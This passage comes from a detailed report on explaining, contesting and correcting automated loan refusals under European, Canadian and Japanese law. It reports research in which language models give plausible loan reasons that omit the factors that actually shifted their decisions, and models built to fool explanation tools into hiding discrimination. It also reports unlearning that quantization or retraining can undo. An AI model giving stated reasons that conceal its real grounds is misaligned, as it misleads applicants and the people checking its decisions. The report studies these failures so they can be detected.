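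Switching the debt ratio from its typical value to the applicant's own lowers the score by 0.10 if missed payments are still at their typical value, and by 0.16 if they have already been switched. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value of the debt ratio is the average, −0.13. Switching missed payments lowers the score by 0.12 before the debt ratio is switched and by 0.18 after, so their Shapley value is −0.15. Income lowers the score by 0.02 in every order, so its value is −0.02. The three values add up to −0.30, the full drop from 0.76 to 0.46.

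### The smallest change that leads to approval

These contributions can mislead if they are read as advice. With a typical debt ratio, the same application would have scored 0.62 and the lender would have approved it. Adding 0.13 back to the applicant's score gives only 0.59, which wrongly suggests that a typical ratio would not have been enough.

| Input changed to the typical value | Contribution | Score after adding it back | Score from the model | Decision |
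|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.62 | Approve |
| Missed payments | −0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | Approve |
| Income | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Refuse |

The two answers differ because debts and missed payments each increase the other's effect in this model. For someone with four missed payments, the debt ratio lowers the model's output by 0.16. The Shapley value averages that with the 0.10 reduction for someone with none. The average is a fair way to divide the 0.30, but it does not predict what happens when one input changes. A letter telling the applicant that her debt ratio alone made no difference would be false, even if the platform had calculated every contribution correctly.

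To find a counterfactual, the platform changes the inputs and reruns the model until the decision changes. At a debt ratio of 0.40 the applicant would score 0.53, at 0.33 she would score 0.59, and at 0.32 she would reach 0.60. To lower her ratio to 0.32 on her present income, she would have to cut her monthly debt payments from €1,296 to €864.

Which change is "smallest" depends on how the platform weighs euros against missed payments, which have no natural common unit. The platform helps the applicant more by giving her one counterfactual for each input that could have changed the decision. The debt counterfactual helps her qualify later. She cannot undo a missed payment, but the counterfactual about missed payments helps her contest any that are not hers.

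The platform must also account for links between inputs. A pay rise to €3,600 would reduce the same debt payments to 36% of the applicant's income, so it would change two inputs at once. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) keeps a borrower's credit balance, limit and utilisation together for a similar reason. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have.

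Neither method establishes why people fail to repay. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that the popular explanation tools SHAP and LIME did not reliably recover the direction or relative strength of true effects in the data, even when the model predicted accurately. The lender can therefore write that missed payments lowered the applicant's score, but not that they make her likely to default.

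### Why explanation methods disagree

SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME creates many altered versions of one application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Both can explain a model without access to its internal workings, and their explanations often differ.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools, and 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

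The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including German Credit, which has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. They measured whether the methods picked the same top factors, ranked them in the same order and agreed on the direction of each factor's effect. On a neural network trained on American defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, perhaps because it has more factors to rank.

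In a separate survey, 14 participants said they encountered such disagreements at work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. The sample is small, but a lender that chose its explanation method by rule of thumb would struggle to defend the choice to a regulator.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) offers a reason for the disagreement. It shows that eight popular methods all replace the model with a simpler approximation near one case, but they define "near" and measure the error differently. Two methods can therefore both work correctly and still identify different factors, so the lender needs to choose a method whose comparison fits the applicant's question.

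The choice of comparison group can change an explanation more than errors in the model do. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit applications, so they knew the true risk behind each one, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. Replacing their fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for 7% of applicants. The leading reason changed for 32% when they compared each refused applicant with the most similar people who had only just passed, rather than with a broader sample of such people.

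In one hand-picked extreme case, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. The main reason depended on which applicants she was compared with, even though her record and the model stayed the same. When she was compared with the broader sample, the late payment was by far the main reason. Her use of credit became the main reason when the comparison was with more similar applicants, who had all had a late payment too but used only 27% of their limits on average.

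According to Sudjianto and Burakov, American credit rules describe comparing an applicant both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score. The GDPR specifies neither comparison. The lender should therefore choose one comparison group, use it for everyone and name it in the letter, so that it can't pick whichever group produces the least embarrassing reason.

Reasons in the middle of the list need the most caution. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared factor rankings across different models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest factors usually kept their places, while those in between often moved. It is better for a letter to give two well-supported reasons than to list five just to fill a template.

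### Explanations that hide a factor

A company may also want its explanation to be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender but used neither on the artificial records that explanation tools generate. On the German loan data, an innocuous factor replaced gender as the top reason in 91% of LIME's explanations. The same happened in 85% of SHAP's explanations, though the model used against SHAP reproduced the original discriminatory decisions only 80% of the time.

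*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of this experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. This helps against a known trick, but a developer who knows which combination the lender uses could try to get around that combination too.

The hypothetical lender's model has only three inputs, and none of them is gender, so an explanation cannot hide the use of a gender field. The risk is greater if the lender licenses a model with 200 inputs from a developer that also supplies the explanations. In that case, the lender should run its own tests on realistic applications.

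### Do explanations help applicants?

An accurate explanation may still not help the applicant. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tested this on 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged the same five invented credit decisions, three of which were wrong, and earned money for correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation.

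The table shows how many participants judged the decisions correctly, and how many felt confident about challenging a wrong one.

| Explanation | All five decisions | Wrong data | Too much weight on one factor | Relevant factor ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used and their importance | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
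| Both combined | 78% | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Both, plus the exact decision rule | 75% | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm felt more confident but made worse judgments overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information made errors harder to spot, or that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule without asking whether the rule made sense. In one case, the algorithm issued a refusal that ignored an income of £280,000. Half the participants who saw all the available data challenged the refusal, compared with fewer than a third of those who also saw the exact rule.

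These results support the Court of Justice's view that handing over a formula is not a sufficient explanation. They also suggest listing the applicant's data first, including data the lender held but the model did not use, and keeping the reasons short.

The experiment probably overstates how well real applicants would do. Participants could compare the algorithm's data with a correct profile line by line, while a real applicant may not remember every payment. The researchers did not include a group without an explanation or a group that received a counterfactual. They also did not test whether people could use an explanation to get a loan later.

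Whether a counterfactual still holds when the applicant reapplies depends partly on the lender. If she spends six months reducing her debt ratio to 0.32, the lender may have a new model by then and refuse her anyway. Before releasing a new version, the lender can test it on the counterfactuals it sent in the past year and count how many would still lead to approval. The lender should also state in the letter that it will assess any new application under the rules that apply at that time.

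### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives good grounds for not copying either text into the letter.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide 2,500 invented loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and checked whether the decision changed. They called a factor hidden if it clearly shifted decisions but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

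Five of the seven models favoured women by about 2 to 3 percentage points, but their answers did not disclose this. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing too high a debt burden, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. Neither answer mentioned religion, and either reason would have looked reasonable in a letter.

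Two models also favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. If the lender let such a model decide from applicants' letters and 2,000 people a month wrote informally, a 4-point effect would deny loans to about 80 of them. The applications were synthetic and the models date from 2025, so the lender would have to measure the effect on its own model and letters.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. Small open models chose between short profiles of films and people, then named a fact that they said a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi added that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect was not statistically significant in a second group. About 32% of the specific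 complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the fact.

Larger models do better on a related test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits would change their own predictions, then made the edits. With each doubling in model size, the predictions changed 12 points more often. This is encouraging. A lender can test such an edit, but the test does not show that the model has listed everything that influenced its decision.

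The reasoning text may contain more than the final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers gave models hints and searched for any mention of them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. These figures come from keyword searches and are approximate. Two automatic graders also gave different overall faithfulness rates, 69.7% and 82.6%, so a vendor's single "faithfulness score" means little without the method used to calculate it.

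*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint. This is a fair objection to tests that only check whether the hint is mentioned, since no explanation lists every influence. But it is little help to a refused applicant, who cannot contest a factor that her refusal letter leaves out.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the further problem that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A lender therefore cannot use a language model's own account as the legal reason for a refusal under the GDPR unless it has other evidence that the account describes the procedure actually applied. Without that evidence, the account would also be risky as a statement of "principal factors" under Bill C-36.

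The lender can still use language models for a narrower task. A model could extract two facts from the letter: whether the applicant temporarily lost income, and when the loss ended. A written rule or a loan officer could then decide. The rule or the officer's reasons would explain the decision, and the applicant could check the two facts. A language model can also turn calculated contributions into plain sentences, provided software checks every number and factor in the text against the original calculation before the lender sends the explanation.

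### Building an explanation service

A platform can calculate an explanation when it makes the decision or when somebody asks for one. With three inputs, Shapley values need eight runs of the model for each applicant, or 96,000 runs a month for 12,000 refusals. That is more than the 40,000 runs needed for scoring, but it takes little compute if the model is small. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation would take more than a million runs per applicant, so platforms use estimates or faster methods designed for particular kinds of model.

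For credit refusals, the lender should calculate explanations straight away, while the model, rules and data are all in place, even though waiting for requests would avoid 99% of this work if only 1% of refused applicants asked. Waiting makes more sense for approvals, which people rarely question.

In either case, the platform needs to keep old versions of the model, because an applicant refused in November may complain in March, after version 4.3 has replaced version 4.2. An explanation generated from version 4.3 would not describe the decision made with version 4.2. The platform should keep the old model, its rules, the typical values and the settings of the explanation tool for as long as the lender keeps the decision records.

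Akoush and colleagues want platforms to let auditors explain any part of a pipeline on demand and add explanation models while the system is running. A regulator's expert could then use a different method to explain an old refusal. Adding a model also creates another component that receives applicants' data, and perhaps another sub-processor.

The explanation must cover the whole pipeline. Suppose the lender adds a rule that refuses anyone with more than five missed payments, whatever their score. An applicant with six missed payments scores 0.66, and the Shapley values for her score rank her debt ratio first. But the rule caused the refusal, so paying off her debts would not have helped. The platform should record which component decided the outcome and test whether each counterfactual changes the final decision once the fraud detector and business rules are applied.

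Explanations also make it easier to copy the model, a risk that Akoush and colleagues call model stealing. A counterfactual shows exactly where refusal turns into approval, so a rival with many test accounts could map the model's decision boundary. The platform can reduce this risk by explaining only genuine applications, limiting repeat requests and leaving out each factor's exact contribution.

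Rounding helps too, but it can make a true explanation false. If the platform rounds the required debt ratio from 0.32 to "about a third", the applicant might aim for 0.33 and be refused with a score of 0.59. "30% or less" is safe because the model gives 0.62 at 0.30. The platform should round towards approval, then run the rounded values through the model.

A simpler model would avoid many of these problems. Slack and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has argued that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly. Lenders have long used scorecards that add or subtract points for each factor. Adding back the points a scorecard deducted for the debt ratio gives the correct new total, because no factor changes the effect of another. Since the lender's current model has only three inputs, the lender should first check whether a scorecard predicts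 repayment nearly as well.

### Checks that expose a false explanation

The lender can run most of these checks without access to the model's internal workings.

| Check | Sign of a false explanation |
|---|---|
| Run the counterfactual through the whole pipeline | The lender would still refuse the applicant |
| Add the Shapley values to the typical applicant's score | The total differs from the applicant's score |
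| Explain the same application 20 times | The leading reason changes |
| Explain a test model that uses only missed payments | The tool names income or debt |
| Compare several equally accurate models | They give different leading reasons |
| Change a factor that the explanation leaves out | The decision changes |

Feature contributions can add up correctly and still rest on a misleading comparison, so a correct sum is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model. Repeating the calculation helps separate real changes from random noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses this approach to test whether SHAP and LIME give different reasons when developers express a number differently, for example as an income band instead of an exact income. It compares any change with the noise each tool produces on the same cases.

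Some models are also harder to explain consistently than others. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes an index of how stable explanations are. In a test using LIME on German Credit data, two models built from decision trees, a random forest and LightGBM, scored 0.79 and 0.64 respectively. A lender could use such an index to choose between two equally accurate models, although a stable explanation can still be consistently wrong.

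*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* found that agreement between equally accurate models is a good sign that an explanation reflects real patterns in the data. If the models disagree, the explanation may still be true of the model that refused the applicant, but the lender should not present it as a fact about borrowers in general.

The best check for deliberate deception is to change a factor the explanation leaves out. The lender should start from real applications, make realistic changes and send them through the ordinary gateway, so that the model cannot easily treat them differently from real ones. If changing only the postcode turns an approval into a refusal, the postcode affected the decision, even if the explanation omits it.

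A language model may change its answer by chance, so the lender needs many pairs of letters. Suppose the lender rewrites 1,000 letters in a more formal tone and the model's recommendation changes for 50 of them. If tone made no difference, about as many should change to "refuse" as to "approve". A split of 40 changes to "approve" and 10 to "refuse" would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

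Arcuschin and colleagues tested their version of this method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants. The method detected 85% of the hidden preferences, but it can only find factors that a person or another model has proposed for testing. The lender should therefore add any factors it suspects, especially those that applicants have complained about.

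## Human review, correction and deletion

An applicant in Germany learns from her refusal letter that she was denied a loan because of three missed payments, which belong to the previous tenant at her address. The GDPR gives her the right to have a person review her application and to have the missed payments removed from her record. An applicant in Canada or Japan could have the record corrected under PIPEDA or the APPI, but neither law would give her the right to have a person review the refusal.

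### What a refused applicant can demand

If the lender automates refusals under the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The lender must respond by the same deadline as for an access request. The reviewer may refuse the loan again, but only after reconsidering the application.

Article 16 requires the lender to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. While the lender checks their accuracy, she can use Article 18 to restrict use of the disputed payment data, which the lender may then store but generally not use against her. The score of 0.58 accurately records what the model returned, so the lender should correct the input and calculate a new score.

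Article 17 of the GDPR lets a loan applicant demand that the lender delete her data if, for example, the lender no longer needs it or used it unlawfully. The lender may keep what it needs for legal claims. Under Article 21, she can object to fraud detection that the lender justifies by its legitimate interests, but not to scoring that it justifies as necessary for the contract.

In Canada, PIPEDA requires the lender to amend information if the applicant shows that it is wrong. If the two still disagree, the lender must record the dispute. The applicant can also withdraw consent, subject to legal or contractual restrictions and reasonable notice, but that does not undo the refusal. PIPEDA has no general right to deletion, though under it organisations should destroy, erase or anonymise information they no longer need.

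Japan puts more of the work on the lender. Under Article 34 in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), a business must investigate when somebody says its data about them are "not factual", then correct any errors and report the result. This helps an applicant who cannot easily prove that she never missed a payment, but the article does not require the lender to make a new credit decision.

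Article 35 of the APPI lets a person demand that a lender stop using or delete their data if the lender broke certain rules, no longer needs the data, suffered a serious breach, or is likely to harm the person's rights and interests. If doing so would be costly or difficult, the lender may protect the person in another way.

The 2026 amendments, which are not yet in force, strengthen this right for two groups. According to A&O Shearman, people under 16 and people whose biometric data a business holds will not have to show a violation to demand that the business stop using their data. The biometric rule mainly targets facial recognition, so it could affect the lender if it checks identities by face. To find the right record, the lender would have to match the applicant's face again. Watanabe reports that the government told the Diet this temporary use is allowed.

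The APPI amendments do not add a right to contest a credit score. When members of the Diet asked about profiling in lending and hiring, the government pointed to the existing ban on improper use and to laws against discrimination in particular sectors. Committees in both chambers asked it to keep studying the question.

Canada's Bill C-36 would allow a rejected loan applicant to make written representations to an employee of the lender, but the House of Commons text does not expressly require that employee to reconsider the refusal or give reasons for upholding it.

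| Demand | GDPR | PIPEDA | APPI | Bill C-36, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | Yes, for automated decisions | No specific right | No specific right | Written representations |
| Correction | Yes | If she demonstrates the error | If the data are not factual | If she demonstrates the error |
| Notice of the correction to recipients | Yes, unless impossible or disproportionate | Where appropriate | Not in Article 34 | Where appropriate |
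| Deletion | On listed grounds | No general right | On listed grounds, or another protective measure | In three situations, with exceptions |

Under the bill, the applicant could have her information deleted if the lender broke the act, if she withdrew consent, or if the lender no longer needed the information for a service she requested. In the last two cases, the lender could refuse if deletion would unduly harm it and that harm outweighed any harm to her. It would then have to tell the new commission why. It could not use this exception for information it had handled unlawfully.

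Removing names from a training file affects applicants' rights to access, correct and delete their data differently under each law. Bill C-36 would exempt de-identified information from these rights, and the APPI exempts pseudonymously processed information. Under the GDPR, the file remains personal data for a lender that can still link its rows to applicants, so a German applicant can still demand deletion.

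An applicant who wants human review or correction as well as deletion should ask for deletion last. If the lender deletes her file first, the reviewer has nothing to examine and she loses her evidence.

### Reviewing every refusal or only contested ones

Checking all 12,000 monthly refusals at 10 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or 12 to 13 full-time officers. If 5% of refused applicants contest the decision, the lender has 600 cases to review. Contested applications often come with bank statements and letters, so 30 minutes each is more realistic. That makes 300 hours, or about two officers.

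The GDPR allows a lender to refuse applications automatically only if an Article 22(2) exception applies. Otherwise, an officer must make a real decision on every application before the lender sends the letter. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* argues that the right to human intervention then serves no purpose, because the review has already happened.

A consumer lender must still review contested refusals, because the Consumer Credit Directive's right to human intervention applies even if an officer made the decision.

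PIPEDA and the APPI permit either design. Bill C-36 would also permit review on request.

Review on request doesn't help people who never ask for it. The lender's impact assessment predicted that wrong data would still cause 90 people a month to be refused a loan. If half of them contest the decision, the other 45 will still be without a loan. The refusal letter should therefore include a link for contesting the decision, and the lender should check whether each error it confirms also affected other applicants.

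### What a reviewer needs

For human involvement to be real under Article 22, the officer who reviews a contested refusal needs authority, competence and data. Guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, state that the data should include anything the applicant adds. The lender should therefore show the officer the three inputs, with the source and date of each, as well as the credit file and the applicant's documents.

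Authority also depends on how the software works. If refusing takes one click but approving takes a form and a manager's signature, officers have an incentive to refuse. Both choices should take the same effort and require the officer to give a reason specific to the application.

### Do reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

Experiments suggest that people often miss a model's errors, even in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

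In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to predict, with help from a risk model, whether borrowers would repay and whether defendants would break their release conditions. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate the model was, and did not rely on it less when it performed worse. They were not professional loan officers, so the result is weaker evidence about trained staff.

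In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. A lender therefore cannot rely on its reviewers to remove bias from a model.

People review a model's output better when they have information the model lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers at an American child welfare hotline. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. The workers, who had heard the calls and could look up other records, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

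*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An officer who has the applicant's bank statements may improve on the model, but one who sees only the same three numbers as the model probably won't.

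The lender could also hide the score until the officer has checked the inputs and recorded a provisional decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion, such as asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so the lender should not choose a review screen based on how much staff like it.

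### Signs of an empty review

A reversal rate close to zero is the clearest warning. Of the lender's 12,000 refusals, 90 result from wrong data. If 45 of those 90 people are among the 600 who contest, officers should reverse at least 7.5% of contested refusals. Even if people contested at random, about four or five of the 600 cases would involve wrong data, and the chance that none did would be about 1%. A lender that reports no reversals for several months probably has a problem with its reviews.

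A high reversal rate needs explaining too. The threshold may be wrong, or officers may be approving everyone who complains. The lender should compare reversal rates between officers and read a sample of files from those with the highest and lowest rates.

The organisation can also test its human review by adding 20 invented applications with planted errors to the queue each month. If officers catch only eight, the review has missed 60% of them. Unopened applicant documents also suggest that the review is inadequate.

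### Following one correction through the system

Suppose the reviewer confirms that the applicant missed no payments. With the correct data, her score from model 4.2 rises from 0.58 to 0.69, above the 0.60 threshold. Changing the number of missed payments from three to zero on the officer's screen does not correct the other copies.

| Place | What has to happen | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file | Break the link to the previous tenant; have the credit bureau correct its file if it mixed up the two people | Lender and bureau |
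| Stored inputs | Replace the three with a zero and recalculate anything derived from it | Platform, for its own store |
| Cached output | Delete the saved score of 0.58 | Platform |
| Logs | Add the correction beside the original entry | Each organisation, for its own logs |
| Decision | Run the corrected inputs through model 4.2 and the approval rule | Platform runs them; lender decides |
| Recipients | Tell everyone who received the wrong data or score | Lender; platform for its sub-processors |
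| Monitoring and training copies | Correct or remove the row | Platform, for the copies it holds |

If the lender reruns the application before fixing the link, the lookup will attach the same payments again. Platforms also sometimes cache outputs to avoid recalculating them. If this one searches its cache by application number instead of by the inputs, it will return 0.58 whatever the lender has corrected.

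The lender should rerun her application on the model version used for the original refusal, because a newer version might produce a refusal for a different reason and hide the effect of the error. Before it lends, it must also check that her circumstances have not changed since November.

Afterwards, the lender can search the records for other applications with the same fault. If the lookup attached old tenants' payments to 30 other people that month, they deserve a new decision too, even if none complained. The platform has to help with this search if the records are on its servers.

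### Deleting ordinary records

Deletion follows much the same process, except that the lender keeps the decision record for possible legal claims. Many organisations struggle with deletion. In a coordinated inquiry into the GDPR's right to erasure, 764 controllers answered questions from national authorities. The resulting report, EDPB (2026), lists seven recurring problems, including a lack of proper internal procedures. Some controllers used weak anonymisation instead of deleting the data. The lender would make the same mistake if it removed the applicant's name from a log but left her exact income, debt ratio and time of application, because anyone with the loan file could still find her row.

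Bill C-36 would require the lender to pass deletion requests to its service providers and ensure that they comply. The platform should confirm which data stores it searched, when its backups expire, and which sub-processors have deleted their copies.

### Why a trained model is harder

Every training example adjusts the same internal numbers, so a trained model has no separate row for the applicant to delete. The only sure way to remove her data is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a repayment model with three inputs is cheap, and the lender can do it at the next scheduled update, but training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. If the platform fine-tuned an existing model on the lender's letters, it can often avoid that expense by keeping the changes in an adapter, a small separate set of numbers. To remove her data, it discards the adapter and trains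 a new one on the remaining letters.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. If the lender's 48,000 yearly letters are split into ten parts, deleting one letter means retraining only one model, on about 4,800 letters. The saving disappears if requests arrive in batches, because a hundred deletions spread at random would almost certainly affect all ten parts.

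Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the influence of selected data without retraining the model from scratch. Developers usually train the model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted information but keeps its other abilities. Tests show that the information often remains in the model.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and compressed them by storing each number in only four bits. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Platforms often compress models to save memory, so a platform could undo a developer's unlearning without knowing it and should test the version it runs.

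In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that developers had tried to remove, then tested them on other removed facts. The retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy, which showed that most of the information was still in the models.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) had more success by training a partly randomised copy of a model to imitate the version that had undergone unlearning. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model never trained on the unwanted data, and it needed 60–80% of the computation of full retraining. That much computation may be worthwhile for removing a dangerous ability, but not for removing one applicant's letter.

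According to Watanabe, the Japanese government accepted in 2026 that no general technique can prove that someone's data has been completely removed from a model. It therefore decided not to require advance reviews or outside audits of models that businesses train under the new statistics exemption, and will rely on guidelines and later investigations. This approach is realistic about the technology, but it gives an applicant little chance of discovering that a deletion failed.

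### When a filter can replace deletion

An output filter blocks certain personal data in a model's answers before anyone sees them, but leaves the model itself unchanged. Of the three laws, the APPI gives filtering the clearest legal basis, because Article 35 accepts alternative measures when deletion is costly or difficult. The filter must still protect the applicant's rights and interests, so blocking her name would not be enough if the model could describe her hospital stay and job.

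Article 17 of the GDPR has no general exception for expensive deletions. Whether it applies to a trained model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs. The EDPB was more cautious that December and required a case-by-case assessment. The Hamburg position is hard to defend for a model that reproduces an applicant's letter when prompted.

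In 2025 guidance, the French data protection authority accepted output filters when retraining would be disproportionate. It preferred filters that apply general rules against revealing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who had asked for deletion. A blacklist creates another file about those people and can block output about others with the same names.

Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that Canadian regulators accepted OpenAI's retired models and new safeguards, which they found had helped with correction and deletion.

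For letters, the lender should use a filter only until the platform has trained a new adapter. Only the platform can find the letter in the training set, retrain without it and remove the old adapter from every server. The platform should not keep the old adapter to reproduce past summaries, because it may still contain the letter and the lender already has the summaries its officers read.

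## Proving compliance to outsiders

A regulator who investigates a refused loan has to rely largely on records that the lender and the platform wrote themselves. A published hash-tree root shows only that nobody changed those records later. For the applicant who scored 0.58, the lender may want to prove that:

- model 4.2 calculated her score
- the model used the inputs in her record
- it ran where the platform's staff could not read her data
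- the reasons in her letter came from the same model
- the platform kept no copies beyond those its contract allows.

The hardest claim to prove is that the platform kept nothing else, because an auditor can inspect every server the platform discloses and still miss a copy on another one. A recent test showed that promises about this can be unreliable. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Each prompt contained unique web links and working login keys for empty accounts, so anyone who used a link or key must have read the prompt.

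Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used secrets planted in prompts, often prompts marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution.

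The lender can run a small version of this test by sending the platform 20 invented letters each month, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would show that somebody had read the letter. Receiving no messages would prove little, because a thief might never write to the address.

### Audits and certificates

Auditors can examine things that customers never see, such as staff access lists and deletion jobs. In North America, software buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls. The report always covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Both give the auditor's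 opinion, but a Type 2 report also lists the tests and any failures, so the lender needs to read the report, not just check that it exists.

ISO certificates cover management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control a type of risk. ISO 27001 deals with information security, ISO 27701 with privacy and ISO 42001 with AI. Under ISO 42001, the platform must keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess their risks and show that its controls work.

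Bandara and colleagues criticise such audits because the evidence can be out of date before the auditor receives it. The objection is stronger against a Type 1 report than a Type 2 report, for which the auditor tests samples from the whole period it covers. They also note that SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI, so an auditor might check who can log in to the model server but not which model scored an applicant.

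Every certificate and report has a scope statement describing what the auditor examined. If the platform's ISO 27001 certificate covers "operation of the scoring service from the Virginia data centre", it is not evidence about the support team in India or the language model that summarises letters. A SOC 2 report may exclude the cloud host and assume that customers do certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of former employees. The lender should compare the scope with its list of sub-processors and check the dates, because a report on the six months to 30 June does not cover a refusal on 3 November.

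Under Article 42 of the GDPR, a company can have particular processing operations certified against criteria approved by a national authority or the EDPB. These certificates last up to three years, and Article 43 sets the rules for the bodies that issue them. In 2022 the EDPB approved Europrivacy as the first seal valid throughout the EU. The lender can use the platform's GDPR certificate to help show that it chose a suitable processor, but under Article 42(4) a certificate does not reduce either company's responsibility. ISO certificates do not count as certification under Article 42, although they may still be useful evidence.

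Bill C-36 would create similar schemes in Canada. According to Gowling WLG, a division of the new commission would approve certification programs, as well as codes of practice that provide substantially equivalent protection. The commissioner could also audit companies. Under the bill's predecessor, C-27, joining a scheme would not have relieved a company of its legal obligations. Japan has had the PrivacyMark since 1998, but the American platform is ineligible because only companies based in Japan can get it.

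None of these certificates settles whether a particular refusal was lawful. Even after the lender's improvements, 90 of its 40,000 monthly decisions are wrong refusals caused by incorrect data. A random sample of 25 decisions would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. An auditor who did find one might record it as a minor exception and still give a favourable opinion, which would not help the applicant.

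### Attestation, step by step

Attestation gives evidence about a particular machine, and it depends on confidential computing. Following an industry consortium, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* defines confidential computing as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment encrypts data in memory with keys that the cloud host's software never receives.

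Before the lender sends a letter to such a machine, the two sides go through these steps:

1. The platform publishes the code of its service. Anyone can build the program from it and calculate the program's hash.
2. When the protected machine starts, its processor hashes the software as it loads. The result is the measurement.
3. The lender sends the machine a random number. The hardware returns a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key created inside the machine, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
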